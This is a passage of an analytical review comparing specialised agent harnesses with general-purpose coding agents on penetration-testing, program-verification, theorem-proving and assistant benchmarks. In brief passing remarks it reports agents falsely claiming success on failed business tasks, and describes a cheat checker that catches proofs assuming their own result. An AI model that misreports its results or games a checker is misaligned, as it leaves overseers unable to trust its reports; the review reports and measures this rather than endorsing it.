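The researchers compared their own Codex runs with published scores for MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 instead of rerunning those tools, so the residual includes every difference between the studies as well as the difference in design.

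PentestGPT V2 scored 85% in the best of its three trials and 83% on average. The Codex figure is an average of two runs. Comparing averages gives a residual of 3.2 points instead of 5.2, which moves the tool down a band, from "may help" to "practically comparable".

MAPTA's full design has a coordinator that plans the work, other agents that carry it out and a validation agent that checks the findings. But David and Gervais used only the coordinator for XBOW, because the tasks were simple enough for one agent. The coordinator worked directly through a command line and Python, and finding the flag took the place of validation. The 9.6 points therefore cannot be evidence for the multi-agent design, and *AWE* even describes MAPTA as general-purpose.

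Some of the lead may come from the settings. David and Gervais ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which lets the model think for longer, while the plain runs used a lower setting. The two groups also tested slightly different copies of the benchmark, because many of the practice applications relied on outdated software and no longer worked. David and Gervais repaired 43, and the later researchers separately repaired about 40. Each task is worth almost one point, so a few differences between the repairs could change the lead noticeably.

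Chance could also explain some of the difference in scores. If the scores are treated as independent, MAPTA's lead is about 1.6 standard errors and PentestGPT V2's is about 1.0. Pairing the results task by task typically halves the variance, which would raise these leads to about 2.2 and 1.4 standard errors. If it does so here, MAPTA's lead is probably real, whatever its cause, but PentestGPT V2's could easily be luck. Liu and Han estimate that detecting a 5-point difference between harnesses 80% of the time takes about 445 tasks. XBOW has less than a quarter of that, so it is too small to support a scale whose bands begin at 0 and 5 points.

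### Success, coverage and cost

The plain agent's results also varied from run to run. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two runs, but only 59 of them were the same. It solved another 22 in just one of the runs, so the two runs together covered 81 tasks, one more than MAPTA solved. With GPT-5.2, the two runs together covered 92 tasks, or 88.5%, which is more than PentestGPT V2's published 85%.

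| Measure | MAPTA, GPT-5 | Codex, GPT-5 | PentestGPT V2, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 76.9% | 67.3% | 83% (85% in best trial) | 79.8% |
| Coverage in two attempts | not reported | 77.9% | not reported | 88.5% |
| Cost per task | $0.206 (mean) | $0.266 (mean) | $0.18 (median) | $0.486 (mean) |

Coverage is useful in this work because the flag shows which attempt succeeded. But Codex had two attempts and MAPTA had one, and a second run of MAPTA would probably have found more flags too. So the result shows that repeated attempts can make up for a lower success rate, but not which system would cover more with equal attempts.

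The extra coverage also costs money. Two full runs of Codex with GPT-5 cost about $55, compared with $21.38 for MAPTA's single run. Repeating only the 34 tasks that failed the first time would reduce the total to about $41, estimated from the average costs of successful and failed attempts. That is still nearly twice as much as MAPTA.

MAPTA was also cheaper for a single run. The total cost per solved task was about $0.27 for MAPTA and $0.40 for Codex. With GPT-5, Codex had not caught up with MAPTA in single-attempt success or cost.

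The comparison between Codex and PentestGPT V2 is less clear. Their success rates were close, but PentestGPT V2's cost of $0.18 is a median and Codex's $0.486 is a mean. Codex's failed attempts cost $1.43 on average and its successful ones $0.25. A few expensive failures can raise the mean a lot and barely affect the median, so these figures do not show whether PentestGPT V2 was cheaper, or by how much.

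### How plain the baseline should be

A plain baseline has to be a working coding agent. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) compares a specialised harness for visual tasks with Codex, using the same open models in both. The specialised harness won on every benchmark with the smaller model and on 20 of 22 with the larger one. But in these runs Codex's sandbox, which limits what an agent can do on a computer, stopped it from starting a command line, so it could evaluate only simple expressions. The specialised harness was therefore compared with a coding agent that could hardly run code, and its lead over a working one could be much smaller.

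The opposite problem is a baseline with too much help. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested coding agents on engineering simulations. One of their benchmarks, FoamBench, has 110 tasks that use OpenFOAM, a program for simulating the flow of fluids. The best specialised score they cite is 88.2%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored differently depending on its access to OpenFOAM tutorials, which are worked examples of simulations:

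| Access to tutorials | Claude Code | Specialised score minus Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | +7.3 points |
| Optional | 92.7% | −4.5 points |
| Required reading | 96.4% | −8.2 points |

Shi and Zhang define their baseline as having no curated reference material, but their headline figure of 96.4% comes from the runs with required tutorials. Only the 80.9% result meets that definition, and it is below the specialised tool's score.

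There is still a good case for giving the general-purpose agent the same reference material as the specialised tool. Specialised simulation tools commonly look up such material, so an agent without it lacks information as well as the tool's specialised design. Someone deciding whether to use a finished tool should compare it with the agent as it comes, but a team deciding whether to build a system of specialised agents should give both systems the same tutorials, because a general-purpose agent with tutorials might be enough.

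Neither comparison establishes whether Claude Code has caught up with the specialised tool, because Shi and Zhang took that tool's score from an earlier publication instead of rerunning it with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model gives Claude Code an advantage of unknown size, which may account for some of its lead with tutorials. Without tutorials, Claude Code trailed despite that advantage.

### Why a residual may not carry over to another model

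The three sources of a score interact, so a harness that gains 10 points with one model will not necessarily gain about 10 with another. Liu and Han ran seven models in their three harnesses and found that harness effects changed direction. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the 445-task set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-Agent by 14 points on a set of 45 harder tasks.

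They tentatively traced the deficit to a small design difference. Qwen3.8-27B often wrote responses that reached the maximum length. Claude Code asked the model to continue when this happened, but OpenCode did not, and almost every attempt that ended this way failed. A model that writes shorter responses would not have this problem. Nadgir and colleagues likewise concluded from their CORE-Bench runs that the effects of model and harness cannot be cleanly separated.

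We therefore can't infer from MAPTA's 9.6 points with GPT-5 how much it would add to GPT-5.5. Measuring that would require running MAPTA with GPT-5.5.

An average can also hide differences between kinds of task. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's harness with deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. On 80 private programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, their scores were 1.25 points apart. But Anthropic's harness trailed by 9 points on the 61 tasks from real software projects and led by almost 24 on the 19 from programming contests. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new tasks. If it holds up, an overall gap near zero could hide a large advantage on the tasks a particular user cares about.

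### One score for model, harness and environment

Most leaderboards do not include a plain baseline. They give one score for the whole system, and readers tend to credit it to the model. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this makes coding benchmarks a poor guide to modern software work, because the score combines the model, the harness and the environment they run in.

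Their main example is the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 is listed there with nine harnesses and scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode, so the model's name alone is a poor guide to the result a user should expect. To show that the environment also matters, they cite more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the company AI21, in which the pass rate changed with the computing resources given to each task, even with the same model and harness.

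All six of the paper's authors work for Tessl, which sells a system for creating, testing and distributing instructions and background knowledge for coding agents. The company benefits if customers believe that the parts around the model matter, which is a reason to look for support elsewhere. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at universities, make much the same argument in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They accept comparisons that either run all the models in one specified harness, or run every model in every harness and report how much of the variation comes from the models, the harnesses and particular combinations of the two.

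Zhang and colleagues argue that, among leading models on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, six leading models in one standard harness scored within 4.9 points of one another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness.

Liu and Han's results give good reason to doubt that the harness usually matters more than the model. On their 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same system. Changing the model altered 26%. These results do not strictly contradict Zhang and colleagues, because Liu and Han's models differed widely in ability and Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases from their claim. But Liu and Han measured how much scores vary when the same system is rerun, which most leaderboard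 comparisons do not.

Agents with similar pass rates can also differ greatly in how much text they process. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points between three harnesses running the same model, but the text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require each submission to state its model, harness version, environment and dataset version, and to include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. They also want benchmarks to test a system's components separately. They agree that a score for the whole system reflects real use, and object only to using that score by itself. They answer the complaint that further tests cost too much by arguing that choosing a system on misleading evidence costs more.

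The complaint about cost is weak for a plain baseline. PentestGPT V2's evaluation cost $2,760 in model fees, by its developers' estimate. Two runs of Codex with GPT-5.2 on XBOW cost about $101.

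## Why stronger models need less specialised machinery

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested several models with both a general-purpose agent and a specialised tool for program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The specialised tool helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones do worse.

Verus is a verifier for Rust, a programming language common in operating systems and other low-level software. A developer states what must be true before a function runs and after it finishes. Verus turns the code and these conditions into logical statements, which an automatic solver tries to prove. The solver often needs hints, called proof annotations. For example, one function calculates the highest memory address a processor can use and must return a number below 2^52. Its developers added annotations that tell the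 solver to reason about the number bit by bit.

Each of the benchmark's 849 tasks is a function or a lemma (an auxiliary theorem) from one of eight real systems, with its annotations removed. The agent has to write new annotations without changing the code or the specification. It passes if Verus accepts the proof and a second program finds no cheating, such as an instruction to assume the result.

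For the generic runs, Yang and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot CLI with most models and Codex with o4-mini. They gave the agent a short prompt, Verus, the Verus standard library and the cheat checker, and let it decide when to stop. The specialised tool, VeruSAGE, adds about 15,600 lines of Python to an earlier tool, AutoVerus. At each step, a planner reads the errors from Verus and the history of attempts, then picks one of more than 16 specialised agents. Each agent applies one technique, such as induction or splitting a proof into cases. A selector then keeps the new version or returns to an older one. The tool stops after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

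| Model | Generic agent | Specialised tool | Residual (points) | Cost per task, generic | Cost per task, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% | +24 | $0.8 | $0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% | +6 | $1.3 | $0.5 |
| Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | −6 | $6.7 | $1.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% | −14 | $5.6 | $1.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 94% | not run | – | $13.7 | – |

The specialised tool does better with GPT-5, but the generic agent does better with Sonnet 4. With GPT-5, the specialised tool alone proved 137 tasks and the generic agent alone proved 83. With Sonnet 4.5, the specialised tool alone proved 28 and the generic agent alone proved 142. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because both systems attempted the same tasks and the splits are lopsided. A ceiling effect can't explain the reversal either. It can shrink the specialised tool's residual advantage when the plain baseline scores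 near 100%, but it can't make that advantage negative.

It is less certain that the models' strength caused the change. Both models that lost points with the specialised tool come from Anthropic, and none of the models that gained points do. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, went from 25% to 45%. Within each company, the residual fell from the older model to the newer one, which supports strength as the cause, but that is only two pairs of models.

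The tool's lead with GPT-5 also comes largely from two of the source projects, a memory allocator and a storage system. Yang and colleagues designed VeruSAGE after studying the human proofs in both projects and interviewing their authors. The two projects account for 152 of the 849 tasks but more than half of GPT-5's net gain. On the remaining tasks, the tool led by only a few points.

### Proofs as code that a computer checks

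One explanation is that proving a Verus program correct is ordinary work for a coding agent. The annotations use Rust syntax, and Verus is a command-line program that prints errors, so the agent can run and revise proofs as it usually does code.

The agents depend on this loop. Sonnet 4.5 ran Verus about ten times per task, and only 3% of its successes needed just one run. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly, using a benchmark of 341 theorems from advanced mathematics. The agent has to prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On the 230 tasks with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 when it had to answer in one reply without tools, and 163 when it could work as an agent. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 3 in one reply and 148 as an agent.

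Arnal and colleagues then removed tools on a sample of 72 tasks. Without the search tool for Lean's mathematics library, both models did about as well as before. Without a way to run Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 tasks, down from 43 or 44, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1, down from between 36 and 38.

Access to a verifier explains why a coding agent can do the job at all, but not why general-purpose agents overtake specialised tools, because o4-mini had the same verifier and proved only 17% of the tasks. Models differ in how well they use the feedback. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude and Gemini models on competition problems in Lean. With 20 independent attempts and no feedback, they all solved around 5%. In a simple loop of proposing a proof, compiling it and revising it, the Claude models proved about three times as many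 theorems as the Gemini models, which lost many rounds to importing parts of the library that did not exist or came from old versions.

If this explanation is right, general-purpose agents should also do worse where mistakes produce no error message. This happened in the harder business tasks that Ivanov and colleagues set, where the agent almost always reported success, even when it had failed.

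### Fixed procedures help weak models and constrain strong ones

Yang and colleagues favour a second explanation, that VeruSAGE supplies skills the weaker models lack and hinders models that already have them. The first half of this explanation has good support. In the generic runs, the final proof contained syntax errors in 38% of o4-mini's tasks and 16% of GPT-5's, but in only about 1% of either Sonnet model's. VeruSAGE includes a Verus tutorial and agents that repair syntax, so it could help o4-mini much more than either Sonnet model.

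VeruSAGE also kept the weaker models working for longer. Without it, o4-mini and GPT-5 stopped after less than four minutes on average, compared with almost 13 with it. A much simpler rule might have achieved part of that gain. In AutoformBench, a model that stops early gets an instruction to continue, which recovered 41 proofs for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 39 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but none for Opus 5. Persistence probably doesn't explain all of VeruSAGE's advantage, though. Yang and colleagues resumed Qwen3.5's generic sessions up to three times when the model stopped without producing a file, and VeruSAGE still scored 20 points higher.

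There is weaker evidence that the procedure constrains strong models. VeruSAGE makes the model fix one error at a time in small steps. On one function from the memory allocator, Sonnet 4.5 took ten steps to find the correct proof this way and exceeded the 20-minute limit. Working freely, it made a 53-line change to the 52-line file and finished in two and a half minutes, on its third try. VeruSAGE's rules also sometimes discarded a promising unfinished proof or rejected a correct one as cheating. These are individual cases, and nobody has counted how many of the 142 lost tasks were lost for these reasons.

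Nadgir and colleagues found something similar on CORE-Bench, where GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a figure in 56% of runs with the specialised CORE-Agent but only 1% of runs with Codex. Such fallbacks account for most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy.

Evidence from other kinds of machinery is mixed. According to *PACE* (2026), Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks and found that adding communicating agents lowers accuracy once a single agent scores above about 45%. VeruSAGE's results reverse at a similar level, somewhere between 50% and 64%. But *PACE* also notes that the high and low single-agent scores came from different benchmarks, so the threshold may reflect the tasks rather than the agent's strength. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested whether coordination becomes less useful as the single agent improves, but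 the results were inconclusive.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) found the reverse pattern on a question-answering benchmark, where extra machinery hurt the weakest model most. A full agent trailed its simplest version by 32% with a model of 8 billion parameters, by 19% with one of 70 billion, and by almost nothing with Claude Haiku 4.5. The results may differ because this study tested general components, such as memory, while VeruSAGE gave o4-mini knowledge of Verus that it plainly lacked. If so, machinery helps a weak model only when it fills a particular gap, and having more components to manage can make the model perform worse.

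### Training in the maker's own harness

VeruSAGE-Bench gives little support to another possible explanation, that a model does better in a generic agent because its maker trained it in that agent. The Claude models beat the specialised tool while running in GitHub's harness rather than Anthropic's, and o4-mini had the lowest score of all even though it ran in OpenAI's own Codex. Training could still explain the advantage if companies teach their models to use a command line and edit files, which nearly every coding harness allows and VeruSAGE does not.

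In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, tested whether Claude Code and Codex beat its own, simpler harnesses. It compared their time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an agent completes about half the time. METR's ReAct harness is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In its more elaborate Triframe harness, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR had not optimised either harness for a particular company's models.

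Neither company's harness had a clear advantage. METR resampled its results many times, and with Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good harnesses would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples, which favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

METR also tested whether a larger token budget would help Claude Code, but raising it from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) barely changed the result. Some doubts about the comparison remain. Preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each company's harness was probably compared with the better of METR's two for that model. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may suit Codex better. People mostly use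 these harnesses interactively, but METR's tasks had no user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work.

A more recent comparison, from November 2026, was also close. Arnal and colleagues ran Opus 5 on all 341 AutoformBench tasks in Claude Code and in their own lightweight loop, with a $200 limit per task in both. Claude Code solved 218 tasks, including 20 that the loop missed, and the loop solved 211, including 13 that Claude Code missed. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten.

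If Claude Code has a real advantage, the transcripts suggest that it is persistence. In 18 of the 20 tasks that only Claude Code solved, both agents followed the same mathematical approach, but the loop stopped with one or two proofs unfinished. On Bézout's theorem, for example, the loop wrote 442 lines and left the core of the argument open, while Claude Code wrote 1,740 and completed it. Arnal and colleagues list three possible reasons, which are training on Claude Code's own tools, its instructions and its way of summarising long conversations, but they could not separate the effects of these. They had also switched off Claude Code's command line and given it the benchmark's Lean tools, which accounted for 61% of its tool calls, so the result is weak evidence of how Claude Code performs as Anthropic ships it.

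Results on other benchmarks are mixed, which suggests that any benefit from training a model in its maker's harness is unreliable. Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score nearly doubled when it was switched to Claude Code, but Opus 4.6 scored lower on Terminal-Bench in Claude Code than in any other harness tested.

### The generic agent spent more

With both Sonnet models, the generic agent cost almost four times as much per task as VeruSAGE. The stronger models might have won simply because more money was spent on each task, which is a serious problem for the other explanations.

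Spending more does not by itself improve results. With GPT-5, the generic agent cost two and a half times as much as VeruSAGE and proved fewer tasks. The generic agent's extra cost came from reading more of the code and the library and proposing larger changes, rather than from more checking. With Sonnet 4.5, it ran Verus 10 times per task, compared with about 24 times in VeruSAGE, and the average times were almost the same, at 7.2 and 6.9 minutes respectively.

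A fair test would give both systems the same budget, but nobody has run one. A small experiment with o4-mini gives a rough estimate of how much repeated runs would help VeruSAGE. Yang and colleagues ran it three times on 100 tasks, and the share of tasks it had proved at least once rose from 41% after the first run to 56% after the third. Verus checks every proof, so a user can safely keep whichever attempt succeeds. With Sonnet 4.5, three runs of VeruSAGE would cost at most $4.41 per task, less than the $5.61 for one run of the generic agent.

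If three runs added 15 points for Sonnet 4.5, as they did for o4-mini, VeruSAGE would reach 82%, about level with the generic agent's 81%. If they removed about a quarter of its failures, also as for o4-mini, it would reach 75%. On these assumptions, equal spending would close between half and all of the gap. The benchmark therefore shows that Sonnet 4.5 proves more in one run of the generic agent than in one run of VeruSAGE, but not that it proves more per dollar.

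The effect of spending is also hard to separate from the effect of the procedure's constraints. VeruSAGE is cheap because it gives the model focused prompts and little room to explore, but these constraints may also hold a strong model back.

### Trained provers and general models in Lean

Lean researchers have more often specialised the model itself, by training it on proofs. Requena and colleagues compared several such provers with a general model, Claude Opus 4.5, in their simple loop. The loop runs for up to 50 rounds. It returns the compiler's errors to the model, gives it search tools and lets it keep notes on what it has learned. PutnamBench contains problems from an American undergraduate competition, and the two FATE sets contain advanced algebra. Brackets show the number of attempts where there was more than one.

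| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 in the simple loop | 54.7% | 66.0% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7.1% (1,024) | 3.0% (64) | 0% (64) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13.0% (184) | 2.0% (64) | 0% (64) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.0% |

The general model easily beat the older trained provers, but it was newer and ran in a better loop. Seed-Prover 1.5, which combines training with an elaborate search, beat the general model on all three sets by 9 to 33 points. However, Seed-Prover 1.5 could use up to ten days of processor time per problem, while the general model's simple loop cost an average of $12.60 per problem, so the scores do not show which approach would do better with equal resources.

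A newer general model has since passed Seed-Prover's PutnamBench score. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training and proved 669 of the 672 problems. This is strong evidence that a prover no longer needs a specially trained model for such problems. It is not evidence against specialised harnesses, because Fable 5 ran in one that tries many proof steps in parallel and hands parts of the proof to further agents, more than 300 for the hardest theorems. The harness's contribution is unknown because Ganguly and colleagues did not run Fable 5 with Lean alone.

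When researchers have compared harnesses more directly, the additions have often still helped. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) tested provers on 183 tasks that involved verifying small programs. Claude Code with some Lean instructions and tools proved 136, slightly more than the specialised prover Aristotle (132) and four times as many as the trained Kimina-Prover. But Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds further search and discussion tools to Claude Code, proved 159. Most of its lead over Claude Code came from the advanced tasks, where it proved 57 and Claude Code proved 40.

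*AIProver* (2026) describes a specially trained Lean model that scores above Codex and below Claude Code overall, but above both on number theory. Claude Code's score rose from 41.9% to 79.8% when it could hand its Lean work to this model, and Codex's rose from 34.1% to 62.4%. The better agent gained more, which is the opposite of the pattern in VeruSAGE-Bench.

A specialised harness may add less when a general-purpose agent can reliably check its own work. *Turing Agent* (2026) compares a specialised harness with Claude Code, using the same two models in both. On translating theorem statements into Lean, the specialised harness led by 17 points with GLM-5.3 and 32 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On producing proofs, it led by 2 points with GLM-5.3 and trailed by 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a translated statement means the same as the original.

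### Program verification since VeruSAGE

Newer general-purpose agents have gone on to harder verification tasks. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) took verified Rust projects and removed the human proofs in stages. The easiest level lacks one lemma, and at the last level the agent has to prove the target with none of the original lemmas. They ran Codex with two GPT-6 models and, in one experiment, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. At the last level, the strongest agent proved 52 of 60 sampled targets, for at most $5 per attempt.

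By a second measure, the same agent could reliably solve only 35% of all levels. The two figures are compatible because the agent failed mostly on targets with many levels, and one target has 894 of the 2,784 levels in the sample.

VeruSAGE-Bench leaves out some of the features that Verus offers for concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time and can interfere with one another. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for these features. Four general-purpose harnesses with GPT-5.6 Luna each repaired between 56 and 64 of 75 individual proofs, but only 5 to 8 of 17 whole modules. Pi, a minimal harness, was among the most successful and had the lowest cost per attempt, and harnesses that used more resources did not repair more proofs. Neither study ran a specialised Verus tool on the same tasks, so the evidence that the advantage has shifted from specialised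 tools to general-purpose agents still comes from 2025 models.

Scores have also risen for programs in other languages. In *AutoSpec* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73% of 159 program-verification tasks in Lean. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) verified 92.7% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, which are written in Dafny, another language with a built-in verifier. Their tool returns the verifier's errors to the model for repair, much as a coding agent would. Ganguly and colleagues resolved 597 of 600 tasks from an industrial benchmark on which specially trained provers had resolved at most 3%. Because their system did so well on the established benchmarks, they built a new one, where it proves 52.7% of a sample.

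### The general argument and its limits

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge of a field. Ivanov and colleagues apply this argument to agents. Developers can add a tool or safeguard for each failure they see, but each addition fixes only one kind of failure, and a better model may make it unnecessary.

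Anthropic made a similar case in its March 2026 post *Agent Harness Design*. Developers add parts to a harness to do what they assume the model cannot do alone, but that assumption may no longer hold for the next model. Anthropic therefore recommends retesting these assumptions as models improve. In the post's example, Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter its own search results. Anthropic sells both the models and a general-purpose harness, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The example also shows that the harness still mattered, since changing it added about 16 points with the same model.

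The argument is about a long-run tendency and doesn't establish when any particular task will stop needing specialised machinery. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on a benchmark of questions for general assistants. The choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 points on the harder questions, and Starace concludes that such gaps will not necessarily shrink as models improve.

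Stronger models reduce the need for some parts of a harness more than others. A stronger model can learn to choose the next proof technique itself, without a planner. But even a strong model needs the outside information that a verifier or a reference library provides. Yang and colleagues tested three models with and without Verus's standard library and the cheat checker. Having both available raised the number of proofs by 26% for GPT-5, 24% for Sonnet 4 and 9% for Sonnet 4.5.

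## Where specialised tools keep their lead

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the accuracy and cost of AI agents on a range of benchmarks. It usually runs models in two kinds of harness, one made for the benchmark and one general-purpose. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's results for 18 models on eight benchmarks and found that most of the benchmark-specific harnesses raised accuracy.

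The specialised harness consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, but on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA it helped some models and hurt others. Some specialised harnesses raised accuracy only by processing much more text.

In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness reached the same accuracy as the general one for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress. The comparison uses the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy in each harness, which may involve different models, so a user who keeps the same model should not expect to save that much.

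### Accuracy on a logit scale

Gundlach and colleagues did not compare the percentages directly. They converted each accuracy p with the *logit transform*:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. At 95% there are 19 successes for every failure, so the logit is ln(19), or about 2.94. At 94% it is about 2.75. Going from 94% to 95% therefore raises the logit by 0.19, while going from 50% to 51% raises it by only 0.04. A system starting at 50% would have to reach almost 55% to gain 0.19.

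The transform is used because an extra point is often harder to gain near the top of a benchmark. Going from 94% to 95% eliminates a sixth of a system's remaining failures, while going from 50% to 51% eliminates a fiftieth.

The logit transform also magnifies chance differences between scores near the top, so one lucky run can look like a large improvement. On CORE-Bench's 45 tasks, going from 43 solved to 44 raises the logit by 0.72, eight times as much as going from 22 to 23.

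### Whether the harness or the model matters more

Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores the model and the harness each explain. They predicted the logit scores from the benchmark and the cost of the run, then added either the model or the harness. Adding the harness improved the prediction more.

Exgentic, a 2026 IBM study, found the opposite, according to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. Exgentic tested five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. Among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of design, although a given model's performance still depended on the design.

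Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, also found that the model matters more than the harness. He analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, which makes it hard to tell the two effects apart. He therefore also analysed 35 runs in which every model had at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and combinations of the two for 5%. With only ten models and ten harnesses, these shares are imprecise, and the harness's share could be from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model's share was 88% and the harness's 8%.

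These findings can all be correct, because the studies compared different harnesses. Exgentic tested only general-purpose designs, with nothing added for any particular benchmark, so its results don't measure the benefit of specialisation, which is mostly what Gundlach and colleagues measured. Their comparison depends heavily on one general harness, in which the model does everything by writing Python code. The specialised harnesses could have looked much less useful if the baseline had been Claude Code.

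The studies also measured different outcomes. Exgentic and Bulut compared performance, while Gundlach and colleagues compared performance at a given price. Stronger models tend to cost more. If a model scores higher but costs ten times as much to run, adjusting for price attributes part of its lead to the price rather than to the model.

The statistical controls also favoured the harness. Most specialised harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the analysis could fit each one's effect to that benchmark, but it gave each model a single effect across all eight. If a model was good at programming and bad at browsing the web, the analysis could only treat it as average at both.

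The range of models compared also matters, as it did in Liu and Han's experiment. Bulut's data include models released years apart, while *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, compares more closely matched models. Moving one model to a better harness raised its score by 11.0 points, while replacing a weaker model with that one in the same harness gained only 5.1 or 6.0 points. If the comparison had included a much weaker model, changing the model would probably have gained more than changing the harness.

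A factor that explains a small share of the variation can still have a large effect. In Bulut's 35 runs, a harness one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 71%. The best harness in his data also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its highest score, 53%, with an agent from the company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses.

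None of these shares should be treated as a constant. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that each benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has results for only two or three harnesses. The paper estimates how reliably 22 benchmarks rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was at least 0.94 on every benchmark for complete systems, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability for models by only about 0.1, because too few harnesses were tested.

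*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives another example of the chance variation that Liu and Han found when they reran systems. Changing the harness altered a model's score by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but rerunning one unchanged set-up altered its score by 2 tasks.

### The controlled comparison on GAIA

In June 2026, Starace ran a controlled experiment that avoids the gaps in leaderboard data by testing each of five models in each of three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions. He published his predictions before collecting the data. One harness was a ReAct loop, one split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before carrying it out. None was built for a narrow field, so the experiment tests the value of added structure rather than specialised knowledge.

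Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, and on the easier questions this held for Anthropic's models. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, which shows no downward trend.

The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7, between 84% and 56%, excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in how Anthropic's service returned web pages. These failures mostly affected the two structured harnesses, and the questions that triggered them may have been harder than the rest. Counting the failures as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The true effect is probably between 14 and 28 points.

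Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for current agents. The ReAct harness had a web browser while the others had a search tool, which may explain part of the difference. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning, and a model that can't reason before it answers has more to gain from a harness that makes it plan. The pattern did not hold for every company's models. On the harder questions, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

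*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* compared a general agent with one whose harness was specialised for the visual puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Both agents used Codex with the same models and reasoning settings. The specialised agent sorted its records by level and attempt, kept a written description of how the game worked, and used a script to restart after a lost game. It scored higher than the general agent, even when both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

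The general agent already knew how levels and restarts worked, and it could organise its records in the same way. When the study changed only the restarts, by having a script control them, the general agent closed 34% to 60% of the gap. It had evidently been using its knowledge poorly, although the study did not rule out that extra computation also contributed to the improvement.

### Quantum chemistry

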